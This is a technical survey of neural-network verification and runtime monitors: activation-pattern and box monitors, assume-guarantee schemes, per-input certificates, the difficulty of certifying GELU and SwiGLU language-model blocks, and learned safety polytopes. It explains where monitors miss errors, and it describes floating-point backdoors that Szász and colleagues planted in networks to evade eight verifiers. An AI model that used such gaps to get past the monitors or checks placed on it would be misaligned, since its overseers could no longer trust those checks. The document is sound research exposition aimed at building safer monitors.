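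Covering the whole input space with local proofs is infeasible in high dimensions. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and each proof covers a box that extends 1/255 either side of its centre in every dimension. Covering the space then takes 16,384 boxes for two inputs and more than $10^{6000}$ for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. Language models have the same problem, since a ten-token prompt has 7,680 input dimensions if each token's vector has 768 entries.

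The cersyve benchmark tests global guarantees, which cover every state in a bounded state space. Each network combines a model of a physical system, its controller and a learned safety certificate. The verifier has to prove that every state the certificate marks as safe satisfies the safety constraints, and that the system never leaves this set of states. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Branch and bound can use large boxes wherever the bounds are tight enough to prove the property, whereas a grid of small boxes over six state variables would need over four trillion proofs.

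Global proofs are sometimes possible for networks with many inputs. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes random logic puzzles as networks with up to 100 inputs, in much the same way as Sälzer and Lange's NP-hardness proof. The input set is the entire cube, and four tools solved all 100 problems. But these networks have one hidden layer and a very regular structure. Among the trained networks in the table above, the proofs that cover a whole input space involve at most six inputs.

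The benchmark closest to an activation monitor is safeNLP. The language model Sentence-BERT turns sentences into vectors, and a classifier with 128 ReLUs takes a 30-dimensional version of these vectors as input. The classifier detects, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each input set is the smallest box that contains the vectors for several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box.

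α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. Verifying a small classifier on top of a language model is therefore practical. However, these proofs start from the vectors and do not cover the language model that produces them. A rewording that the designers did not try may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may be a vector that no sentence produces.

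### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. The penalties don't distinguish false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94 and nnenum 58. α,β-CROWN received one, on a problem that no tool settled. That penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample, because an uncontradicted proof would have counted as correct.

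A low penalty count is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. It still reported 204 proofs and received only two penalties.

The official ViT ranking has the same weakness. ACT ranked first, reporting proofs for all 200 problems in roughly a second each, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed almost all images with known counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" without analyzing the network would have received the same score as ACT. ACT's answers may all be correct, but α,β-CROWN's figure of 123 is better supported.

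Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can expose bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to make mistakes on a few chosen inputs and behave robustly almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks miss the mistakes. Its 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2026 competition included 60 problems inspired by this work. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

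### Rounding and the 2026 rules

Some disagreements between tools come from floating-point rounding. Jia and Rinard showed that ignoring rounding can make a verifier unsound in practice (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020). For a trained network, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

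To allow for rounding errors, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. In the two-unit example, the highest possible score is 2, so no input in the square reaches an alarm threshold of 2.00005, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would make $(1, 0)$ an acceptable counterexample.

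This is why near misses could not overrule another tool's proof in 2026. The organisers also required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and they recomputed its output with one fixed version of the software. This makes results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so the results in borderline cases still depend on how it does the arithmetic.

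Szász and colleagues show that a running program can differ from the ideal network by much more than a rounding error. They added a unit that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ to an image classifier. The result is 0 in single precision and 1, the correct value, in double precision, and they connected the unit so that one of these results would cause wrong classifications. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

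Other versions of the attack detect the order in which the computer adds numbers. One network built this way, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all of them missed both the precision attack and the hardest version of the order attack.

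These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary rounding usually has much smaller effects. A monitor's developer can guard against ordinary rounding by proving that the score stays below the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error. This margin doesn't protect against planted units like these unless the bound on rounding error accounts for them. Szász and colleagues suggest making the deployed program deterministic and having the verifier use the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations.

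## Runtime monitors built from activation patterns

Proving a property for every possible input is infeasible for most large trained networks, but a monitor only has to check the inputs the network receives. Researchers, most of them working on autonomous driving, have built several monitors from activation patterns and the regions these patterns define. Each monitor comes with a theorem, but most of the theorems concern novelty or false alarms, and only one design is guaranteed to catch every unsafe output.

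### Storing the patterns seen in training

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor for image classifiers that watches one ReLU layer near the output. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network again. For each class, the monitor stores the layer's activation pattern for every image of that class that the network classifies correctly. At run time, the network assigns a class to a new image, and the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is not among those stored for that class.

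The sets can be large, so the monitor stores each one as a binary decision diagram (BDD). This is a graph of yes-or-no questions, each about one unit, in which identical parts are merged. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the diagram holds.

Requiring an exact match would cause too many alarms, so the developer widens each set by Hamming distance, the number of units on which two patterns differ. The algorithm lets each unit in turn take either state. From the pattern 001 it produces –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash means "on or off". Together these include every pattern that differs from 001 in at most one unit. Repeating the step $\gamma$ times adds every pattern within distance $\gamma$.

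Widening can easily go too far. In the two-unit network on the square, suppose all the training inputs of a class come from the right and top triangles. The stored patterns are on–on and on–off, so the monitor flags inputs from the other two triangles. Widening by a distance of one adds both missing patterns, so the monitor no longer flags any input.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested the monitor on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs:

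| Images | Allowed distance | Share flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The traffic-sign network misclassifies about 3.27% of images, so an unwidened monitor that flags 32.92% of them mostly flags images the network classified correctly. Widening the monitor makes each alarm more informative, but it also makes the monitor miss more of the network's errors. The digit network misclassifies 1.19% of images, which implies that the monitor flagged about 69% of the network's errors at distance 0 and only 16% at distance 2.

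The traffic-sign results are weaker evidence than they appear. That monitor covers only the stop sign and reads a quarter of the layer's 84 units. All eight percentages are consistent with counts out of 240 images, including 79 alarms with 8 errors at distance 0 and 11 alarms with 6 errors at distance 3. If those are the real counts, the 54.54% figure is based on only 11 alarms.

To state the guarantee, let $F_c$ be the set of activations whose pattern is missing from the widened set for class $c$. Then

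$$\text{for every correctly classified training image } x \text{ of class } c, \quad h(x) \notin F_c.$$

This is the central claim with a finite list of training images as its input set. It needs no verifier, because the developer builds $F_c$ to avoid those images. An alarm therefore proves that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within distance $\gamma$ of the new one. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka conclude that a report of an unseen pattern is always genuine. That is true, but the report only establishes that the pattern is novel, and most of the novel patterns in the table belonged to correctly classified images. The absence of an alarm proves even less, since about 31% of the digit network's errors had patterns that also occurred in training.

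Perception monitors rely on this kind of indirect evidence because the ground truth is unavailable at run time, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. A car's software, for example, has no list of the pedestrians actually present to compare with the detector's output.

BDDs also limit the monitored layer to about 200 units in practice. For larger layers, the 2018 monitor reads only the units that most influence the predicted class, as measured by the gradient. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a later version that stores the patterns in an array instead of a BDD and compares each new pattern with all of them in parallel on a graphics processor. On–off patterns are still in use, and *TRIM* (2026) lists binarised activations among the techniques that help find objects a camera-based detector has missed.

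### Boxes around activations

A pattern records whether each unit is on but not how large its output is. In the two-unit network, the inputs $(0.2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ share a pattern, although their activations are $(0.2, 0.2)$ and $(1, 1)$. If all the training activations were close to $(0.2, 0.2)$, a pattern monitor would not flag $(1, 1)$.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store ranges instead. For each class, they collect the activations of the correctly classified training images, group them into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a new input if its activation lies in one of the predicted class's boxes. It can cover several layers at once, raising an alarm if the activation at any of them falls outside that class's boxes. A box for $d$ units takes $2d$ numbers to store and $d$ comparisons to check. The method works with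 any activation function.

As with patterns, a monitor built from boxes is guaranteed never to reject an input that the developer used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues add a stronger result for boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class could enlarge them. If the boxes have converged, the network's predicted class is wrong whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This result depends heavily on convergence, which a finite training set cannot establish because the condition covers every input of the known classes. To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues built boxes from the test images as well, which removed the false alarms on those images, as the basic guarantee implies.

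An activation inside a box does not establish the input's true class, because a novel object can produce activations in the same ranges as a familiar one.

In their experiments, which trained networks on some classes and treated the rest as novel, each check against the boxes took less than a millisecond. Checking 10,000 MNIST images against boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, while a pattern monitor on a single layer took 17 seconds. For a layer of 84 units, 8 GB of memory was not enough to build the pattern monitor. Octagons, which are more precise than boxes because they also limit combinations of each pair of units, took 121 seconds in one layer, found fewer novel images than boxes in four layers, and raised more false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes after a preliminary study of zonotopes and polyhedra,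 partly because of the computation those shapes need.

How well a novelty monitor works depends heavily on the kind of novelty. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) compared 19 detectors on an MNIST classifier, scoring them from 0 to 100, with random guessing at 50. The comparison leaves out box monitors, which have no single threshold to vary. The GradNorm detector had the best score for images with added noise, 89, but scored 0 for images with inverted colours. A developer who tests only on noise could easily choose a monitor that fails on other kinds of novelty.

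### Bounds computed while building the monitor

Small changes in lighting can push an activation just outside the stored set. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes this problem in a vehicle on a laboratory race track, where monitors raised too many alarms in ordinary conditions.

Cheng solves this by storing more than one activation for each training input. The developer chooses a size $\Delta$ and uses interval arithmetic, a form of bound propagation, to compute ranges that contain the activations of every input within $\Delta$ of the training input in each coordinate. A box monitor expands its box to include these ranges. A pattern monitor stores a unit as on if its whole range is above zero, off if the whole range is at or below zero, and "either" otherwise.

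With $\Delta = 0.1$ in the two-unit network, the pre-activations around the training input $(0.5, 0)$ stay in the box $[0.3, 0.7] \times [0.3, 0.7]$, so the only stored pattern is on–on. Around $(0.5, 0.45)$, the second pre-activation ranges from −0.15 to 0.25, so the monitor stores both on–on and on–off.

The resulting guarantee covers infinitely many inputs:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ within } \Delta \text{ of a training input}, \quad h(x) \notin F.$$

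An alarm now proves that no training input is within $\Delta$ of the new one. The developer can also measure this distance in an inner layer's activations instead of in pixels.

This proves unreachability over a continuous set, and the proof always succeeds. In ordinary verification, the flagged region $F$ is fixed, and loose bounds may fail to settle whether it is reachable. Here the bounds determine $F$, so loose bounds shrink it and the monitor misses more. For a very deep network, interval arithmetic could produce ranges so wide that the monitor accepts almost anything, yet its certificate would still be valid.

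The new construction reduced the false-alarm rate on the race track from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but describes the evaluation as preliminary. Some other monitors had no false alarms but raised very few alarms of any kind. The theorem limits only false alarms, so it does not distinguish these monitors from useful ones.

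### Activation patterns as specifications

Patterns can also define the input set of a proof. Most certificates for image classifiers cover a norm ball, the set of all images that differ from a given image by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. Geng, Le and colleagues observe in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) that these balls are too small for a proof to cover many new images. The largest $\varepsilon$ in the 2021 verification competition's MNIST problems was 0.05, while any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. A proof about the ball around one image therefore covers no other image of the same digit in the data.

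Their alternative, a neural activation pattern (NAP), fixes the states of some units and leaves the rest free. To find one for the digit 1, the developer runs all the training images of a 1 through the network. The pattern fixes a unit as "on" if it is on for at least a share $\delta$ of these images, and as "off" if it is off for at least that share. The input set is every possible image that produces these states. Leaving a unit free merges regions on both sides of its boundary, so the set is a union of activation regions. The union can be large, irregular and non-convex.

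Fixing units also makes verification easier, because a unit with a fixed state needs no relaxation or split. In an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units, the pattern for the digit 0 at $\delta = 0.99$ fixes 751 of the 1,024 units, so the verifier has to split at most 273.

The main experiment used that network and the digit 1. When each pixel of one test image could change by up to 0.2, the verifier Marabou found misclassified inputs. With the pattern at $\delta = 0.99$ and no limit on pixel changes, it proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1. The proof covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. A looser pattern, with $\delta = 1$, covers 99% of them, but too many other inputs also follow it. Even with the 0.2 limit, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits for this pattern.

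Patterns for different digits should not overlap. At $\delta = 1$, Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that followed the patterns of any two digits at once. At $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no such input exists for any pair of digits.

They also combined patterns with norm balls, using seven MNIST images that have known adversarial examples nearby. For six of the seven, Marabou proved that every input within 0.3 of the image that also follows the class's pattern gets the correct label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a looser test that considered only one wrong label per image succeeded for three of seven images at a distance of 0.12. The network still misclassifies the adversarial examples. The proofs don't cover them because they fall outside the pattern, but an attacker can still use them.

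The theorem also guarantees only what the network will answer, not that the answer is correct. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that the verified pattern for the digit 1 assigns to 1. The network's answer is already visible at run time, but the proof adds that every other input with the same fixed states gets the same answer.

Many of the fixed units turn out to be unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for patterns from which no unit can be freed without losing the proof. Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, frees one unit at a time, runs the verifier again, and fixes the unit once more if the proof fails. A faster version frees random groups of units. A third method, OptAdvPrune, starts from adversarial examples and keeps the units whose states differ between those examples and the class's pattern. The results for the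 digit 0 were:

| Method | Fixed units | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

Coarsen freed 271 units, after which the proof covered nearly all the test images. The paper estimates that the input set grew by a factor of about $10^8$, based on a box extended from a central image along each pixel axis until it leaves the set. The box's corners may lie outside the set, so this factor is only a rough indication, and coverage of test images is better evidence. Whether the result is minimal also depends on the verifier, because Coarsen keeps a unit fixed whenever a verifier call takes more than five minutes.

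The method has not scaled to large networks. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 units in the layers under study, Geng, Wang and colleagues could estimate patterns but not verify them. The estimated patterns rejected every adversarial example in a test with 100 examples per image. The two standard attacks that produced these examples were designed to change the network's answer, and an attack designed to match the pattern as well would be a harder test.

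### Proving the later layers and monitoring the early ones

All the monitors so far leave a gap between an unusual activation and a bad output. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, close part of it by combining a proof with a run-time check. They split the network at the monitored layer. The early layers compute the activation $h(x)$, and the later layers turn it into an output $g(h(x))$. Let $B$ be a set of unsafe outputs, defined by linear inequalities, and let $S$ be a polyhedron of activations. A verifier proves, before deployment, that

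$$\text{for every } v \in S, \quad g(v) \notin B.$$

At run time, the monitor checks whether $h(x) \in S$ and raises an alarm if not. Every input that passes the check has a safe output. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof assumes that $h(x) \in S$ and relies on the monitor to check it.

The proof doesn't have to cover the early layers, because the monitor reads their actual output at runtime. A static proof would have to bound every activation they could produce. So the early layers can have millions of units and contain operations that no verifier handles. The input set doesn't have to be defined either, which matters for camera images, because nobody can write "a realistic road scene" as constraints on pixels.

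This scheme also guarantees no misses. The flagged region is everything outside $S$, and the theorem implies that it contains every input with an output in $B$. This guarantee is possible only because harm is formally defined here, for example as a range of steering angles.

Choosing $S$ is the hard part. If $S$ contains every activation the early layers could produce, the monitor is unnecessary, but the proof usually fails. Cheng, Huang and colleagues instead build $S$ from the activations of the training images. The simplest choice is the box bounded by each unit's smallest and largest values, but they found that it was often too coarse, so they also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring units.

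The two-unit network shows why differences help. Suppose three training inputs give the activations $(0.2, 0.3)$, $(0.6, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0.9)$, that the later layers compute $y = |h_1 - h_2|$, and that outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe. The box around the activations is $[0.2, 1] \times [0.3, 0.9]$. It contains $(1, 0.3)$, where $y = 0.7$, so the proof fails. But in the training data, $h_1 - h_2$ was always between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding this limit to $S$ gives $y \le 0.1$, so the proof succeeds.

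Once an activation leaves $S$, the proof no longer applies, and the output may be safe or unsafe. The input $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives the activation $(1, 0)$ and the unsafe output $y = 1$. The input $(1, 0)$ gives the activation $(1, 1)$, which is just outside the box, and the safe output $y = 0$. The monitor flags both. A fallback, such as a backup controller or a human, then has to take over. If alarms are frequent, the fallback is in control much of the time, and the safety of the whole system depends on it even when they are rare.

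Developers may want to enlarge $S$ as new data arrives, but they then have to prove the property again for the larger set. Cheng and Yan, in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, describe this as a general problem in autonomous driving, where new examples and further training can both invalidate an earlier proof. The conditional scheme partly avoids this problem because retraining only the early layers does not affect the theorem about $g$ and $S$, although activations may fall outside $S$ more often.

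Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied the scheme to an Audi network that uses camera images to compute the next point and direction for a car to follow. The training images came from a section of the German A9 motorway. They proved that, as long as the activation stays in $S$, the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove the stronger property that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason.

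These properties have a second condition, which is that the road bends to the right. To let the verifier identify this condition, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, on the activations and proved the property only for activations that the probe classifies as a right-hand bend. The proof does not cover images where the probe misses a bend, so if the probe misses one with probability $\gamma$, the guarantee holds only with probability $1 - \gamma$. For some properties, no usable probe existed. A classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because layers close to the output no longer contained the information.

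### A certificate for each input

A monitor can also compute a small certificate for each input as it arrives, using the input's own activation region. Fix the activation pattern of $x$. On its region, the pre-activation of unit $i$ is $a_i \cdot x + c_i$, and a linear probe's score $s$ is affine, with some gradient $g$. The distance from $x$ to the nearest boundary of the region is

$$r = \min_i \frac{|a_i \cdot x + c_i|}{\lVert a_i \rVert},$$

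where units with $a_i = 0$ do not count, because their pre-activation is constant. Redundant inequalities do not affect the result, since a ball that fits inside the region satisfies them too. Within any distance $\rho \le r$, the score is at most $s(x) + \rho \lVert g \rVert$. If the monitor has threshold $t$ and does not flag $x$, its verdict therefore cannot change within a distance of

$$\min\left(r,\ \frac{t - s(x)}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

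In the two-unit network, the point $x = (0.5, 0)$ has a score of 1 and is $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$ from the nearest region boundary. Inside the ball of that radius around $x$, the score is $2x_1$. Its gradient has length 2, so the score stays below $1 + 2 \times 0.354 \approx 1.71$. The alarm threshold is 2.5, so no input in the ball can set off the alarm.

This takes one pass through the network and some matrix products, without a solver or search. The certificate is conservative. If inputs outside the square are allowed, the nearest input that reaches a score of 2.5 is $(1.25, 0)$, at a distance of 0.75, but the certified radius is only 0.354 because the certificate uses only one region. At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, which lies on a diagonal, the certified radius is zero although the score is only 1. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest that $r$ is usually tiny in large networks.

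A larger certificate has to include neighbouring regions, and checking them at run time is feasible for small networks. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) do this for a satellite approaching another in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. A ReLU network serves as the barrier function, which is meant to mark off the states from which the satellite stays safe. At each step, the monitor computes a set that contains every state the satellite could reach within a fixed time. If this set includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds an activation region on the barrier between the current state and the unsafe one. It checks the barrier's conditions there with linear inequalities, then moves on to regions whose activation patterns differ in one unit. If a check fails, a fail-safe takes over.

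The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 units, a static verifier ran for two hours without returning an answer. The monitor found violations of the barrier's conditions in 5 of 323 simulated flights with a 4-second lookahead, and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. The soundness theorem requires every check to finish before the next observation, so the average time does not show that the theorem applies. The satellite's state has only six dimensions, and the monitor may still have to check many regions near the barrier.

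## MLP blocks in language models

The MLP block is the part of a language model that most resembles the networks discussed so far. It processes each token separately, so its input is a single residual vector of fixed dimension (768 in the smallest GPT-2 model). How much of the description in terms of piecewise-linear regions still holds depends mainly on the block's activation function, and most current models use one for which it does not hold.

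### ReLU blocks

A block with ReLU units turns an input vector $v$ into

$$\mathrm{MLP}(v) = W_{\text{out}}\max(0,\ W_{\text{in}}v + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

An MLP block is a network with one hidden layer, so hyperplanes cut its input space into polyhedra, and the block is affine on each one. Every token passes through the same weights, so all tokens share one partition, although they usually fall in different regions (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024, *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*).

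Before a residual vector $r$ enters the block, many models normalize it by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, $\mathrm{rms}(r)$, and rescaling each coordinate by a learned constant. Many current models also leave out the constants $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$. Without these constants, dividing by $\mathrm{rms}(r)$ doesn't change which units are on, because dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of a weighted sum. The regions are then cones that meet at the origin. Within a cone, the block's output is $Ar/\mathrm{rms}(r)$ for some matrix $A$. This is not affine in $r$, since doubling $r$ leaves the output unchanged, so the piecewise-linear description is exact for the normalized vector $v$ rather than for $r$.

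### Soft regions

A ReLU chooses between two affine functions, 0 and $z$. It gives $z$ a weight of 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Smooth activation functions replace this choice with a weighted average:

$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot z.$$

In GELU, which GPT-2 uses, the weight $p$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It is 0.16 at $z=-1$, 0.84 at $z=1$ and 0.999 at $z=3$. In SiLU, also called Swish, $p$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

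An input to a GELU block therefore belongs to several regions at once, to different degrees. Black, Sharkey and colleagues explain in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) that the block's map at a given input is a blend of all the regions' affine maps, weighted by these degrees. Balestriero and colleagues call the resulting formula exact for language models. It describes the block exactly, but the weights change with every small change in the input, so no single affine map holds across any region. Ma and Wolfinger state in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) that the theorem about linear regions does not directly hold for such models.

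One way to make a model piecewise linear is to replace each smooth function in it with a small ReLU network that approximates the function closely on a dataset. Proponents argue that the error only needs to be small where real data lies. That may be enough for interpreting a model, but a certificate needs an error bound for every vector in the input set.

Such a bound is easy to find for GELU, which is never above ReLU and never more than about 0.17 below it. If a probe's score depends on unit $j$ with weight $c_j$, a verifier can analyse the ReLU version of the block and add $0.17\,|c_j|$ to its upper bound on the score for every negative $c_j$. The resulting bound is sound but can be loose. For example, if 1,536 of the weights equal $-0.01$, the correction is about 2.6. Using each unit's own input range tightens the bound, because the gap between GELU and ReLU is below 0.005 when $|z| >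 3$.

### Gated blocks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, report that gated units have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU units in language models. The most common version is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each SwiGLU unit computes two linear functions of $v$, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$, and outputs

$$u \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(g).$$

Replacing SiLU with ReLU doesn't make this piecewise linear. To see why, take one unit with $g = x_1 + x_2$ and $u = x_1 - x_2$, the two pre-activations from the earlier example on the square. When the gate is on, the output is

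$$\max(0,g)\cdot u = (x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2,$$

and when it is off, the output is 0. The unit still has two polyhedral regions, but on one of them it is quadratic.

This removes the main advantage of regions for proofs. The output is 0 at all four corners of the square but reaches 1 at $(1,0)$ and $-1$ at $(0,1)$. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, so it cannot find this unit's maximum or minimum. A verifier would have to maximize a quadratic function that is neither convex nor concave, which is NP-hard in general, even within a single region.

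Branch and bound also becomes harder. Interval arithmetic gives $\max(0,g)$ a range of 0 to 2 and $u$ a range of $-2$ to 2, so it bounds the output by 4. Splitting on the gate's state does not tighten this bound, because both ranges stay the same in the branch where the gate is on. Fixing every gate no longer gives an exact answer, so the verifier also has to split the ranges of values.

Developers can convert SwiGLU models to ReLU, usually for speed, since the computer can skip units that are off. If the conversion changes only the gate function, the product remains and the block is piecewise quadratic. Liu and colleagues note that these conversions typically require changes to the architecture or expensive retraining. Exact regions are therefore rarely available for an existing model without extra work. The difficulty of conversion doesn't settle whether a model trained with ReLU from the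 start would be competitive today.

The activation function may matter less for performance than its popularity suggests. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Dooms and colleagues that gated blocks with no activation function are competitive at language modelling. Such a block multiplies two linear functions, so it computes a single quadratic function for all inputs and has no linear regions to enumerate.

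### What region-based analysis has found

Even approximate regions might help explain what a model has learned. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. They propose groups of neighbouring regions as a better unit of meaning than single neurons, because neighbouring regions apply similar affine maps. They call this view the polytope lens.

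Black and colleagues recorded which MLP units in GPT-2 small had positive pre-activations for each token in a sample of text, then grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many of the groups had a recognisable meaning. One early-layer group contained "http" and "https", and a later-layer group contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials. They also grouped the activations themselves, and judged that most of those groups had a single meaning.

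These results do not show that regions are better than directions. Black and colleagues expected any small enough neighbourhood of activations to have one meaning, because the network's function is roughly smooth. Most of the directions they extracted from layer 4 of GPT-2 small with a standard method also had a single meaning.

They also predicted that region boundaries would be denser between inputs with different meanings. They tested this only on InceptionV1, by counting the units whose state differed between two images and dividing by the distance between the images' activations. The density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. In an untrained network, the density was not lower between images of the same class. A third prediction, that scaling an activation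 up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense, was only partly right, because the class often changed in areas with few boundaries.

Balestriero and colleagues used regions to detect toxic text. For each MLP block, they compute seven numbers from a prompt:

- the share of gates that are positive, summarised across tokens by its mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation;
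- the distance from a token's vector to the nearest gate boundary, summarised by its minimum, mean and standard deviation.

Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks, which gives 224 numbers per prompt. The released code takes them only from the gate $g$, not from $u$. A linear classifier trained on these numbers ranked a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one 99.18% of the time, compared with 82.08% for the best of six existing toxicity classifiers. A version using only the first three blocks reached 94.68% and took about 5 milliseconds per text.

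The 99.18% figure probably overstates how well the method recognises toxicity. An appendix indicates that the toxic texts in the main evaluation included Wikipedia comments but the non-toxic texts did not. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising Wikipedia comments, since it can identify a text's source very accurately from the same 224 numbers. When non-toxic Wikipedia comments were included, the result fell to 89.80% for Llama 2 7B and 88.14% for Mistral 7B.

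The polytope-lens experiments and the toxicity detector are empirical, and neither certifies anything. The distance feature does have an exact meaning, which is that no gate changes sign if the token's vector moves by less than that distance. But a SwiGLU block's output can change considerably without any gate changing sign.

Balogh measured how far MLP blocks are from being linear by replacing one block at a time with the affine map that best fits its behaviour on 10,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by more than 3.7%, but replacing the first block of Pythia-2.8B raised its perplexity by 513%.

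A nearly affine block would be easy to certify given a bound on the affine map's error, but these averages do not provide one. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the block with the affine map increased the prediction loss by 0.003 for the median token and by 0.45 or more for the worst 5%. Balogh also divided the residual vectors at three layers into 20 clusters each, looking for areas where the affine map is reliably good enough. None of the clusters qualified, so there is no obvious part of the space to restrict a proof to.

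### Linear maps that hold for one prompt

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a linear map can reproduce an entire language model's output for a given prompt almost exactly. Golden tested this on several model families, including a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. With single-precision arithmetic, the relative error was about one in a million. Each map is valid only at the prompt for which Golden computed it, whereas the affine map of a linear region is valid throughout that region.

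The method runs the model on a prompt and freezes some of the numbers it computes. In a SwiGLU unit, it holds $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ constant and lets only $u$ vary. It also freezes the attention weights and the divisors used in normalization. The resulting function is linear in the token vectors, and it gives the model's output for that prompt because the frozen numbers were computed on the same prompt.

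In the quadratic unit above, the gate equals 1 at $(1,0)$, so freezing it there gives the linear map $x_1 - x_2$. The map and the unit both give 1 at $(1,0)$, but at $(0.5, 0)$ the map gives 0.5 and the unit gives 0.25. Their gradients differ even at $(1,0)$, where the map's is $(1,-1)$ and the unit's is $(2,0)$. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the affine map computed at one input is exact throughout that input's region.

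Golden says that the reconstruction doesn't hold in the neighbourhood of the prompt. The maps are useful for interpretation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main components correspond to words such as "bridge" and "most", which is the model's prediction. To use such a map in a certificate, a verifier would also have to bound how much each frozen number can change over the input set.

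### Learned safety polytopes

Another approach is to learn a polyhedron of safe activations from examples. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, call their version SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A small encoder, consisting of a linear layer and a ReLU, turns a language model's activation into a feature vector $f$. The safe set is then

$$\{f : \phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K\}.$$

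Training adjusts the encoder, the directions $\phi_k$ and the thresholds $\xi_k$ so that safe examples satisfy all $K$ inequalities and each unsafe example violates at least one. If an activation falls outside the set during generation, SaP searches for a nearby activation inside it and continues from there.

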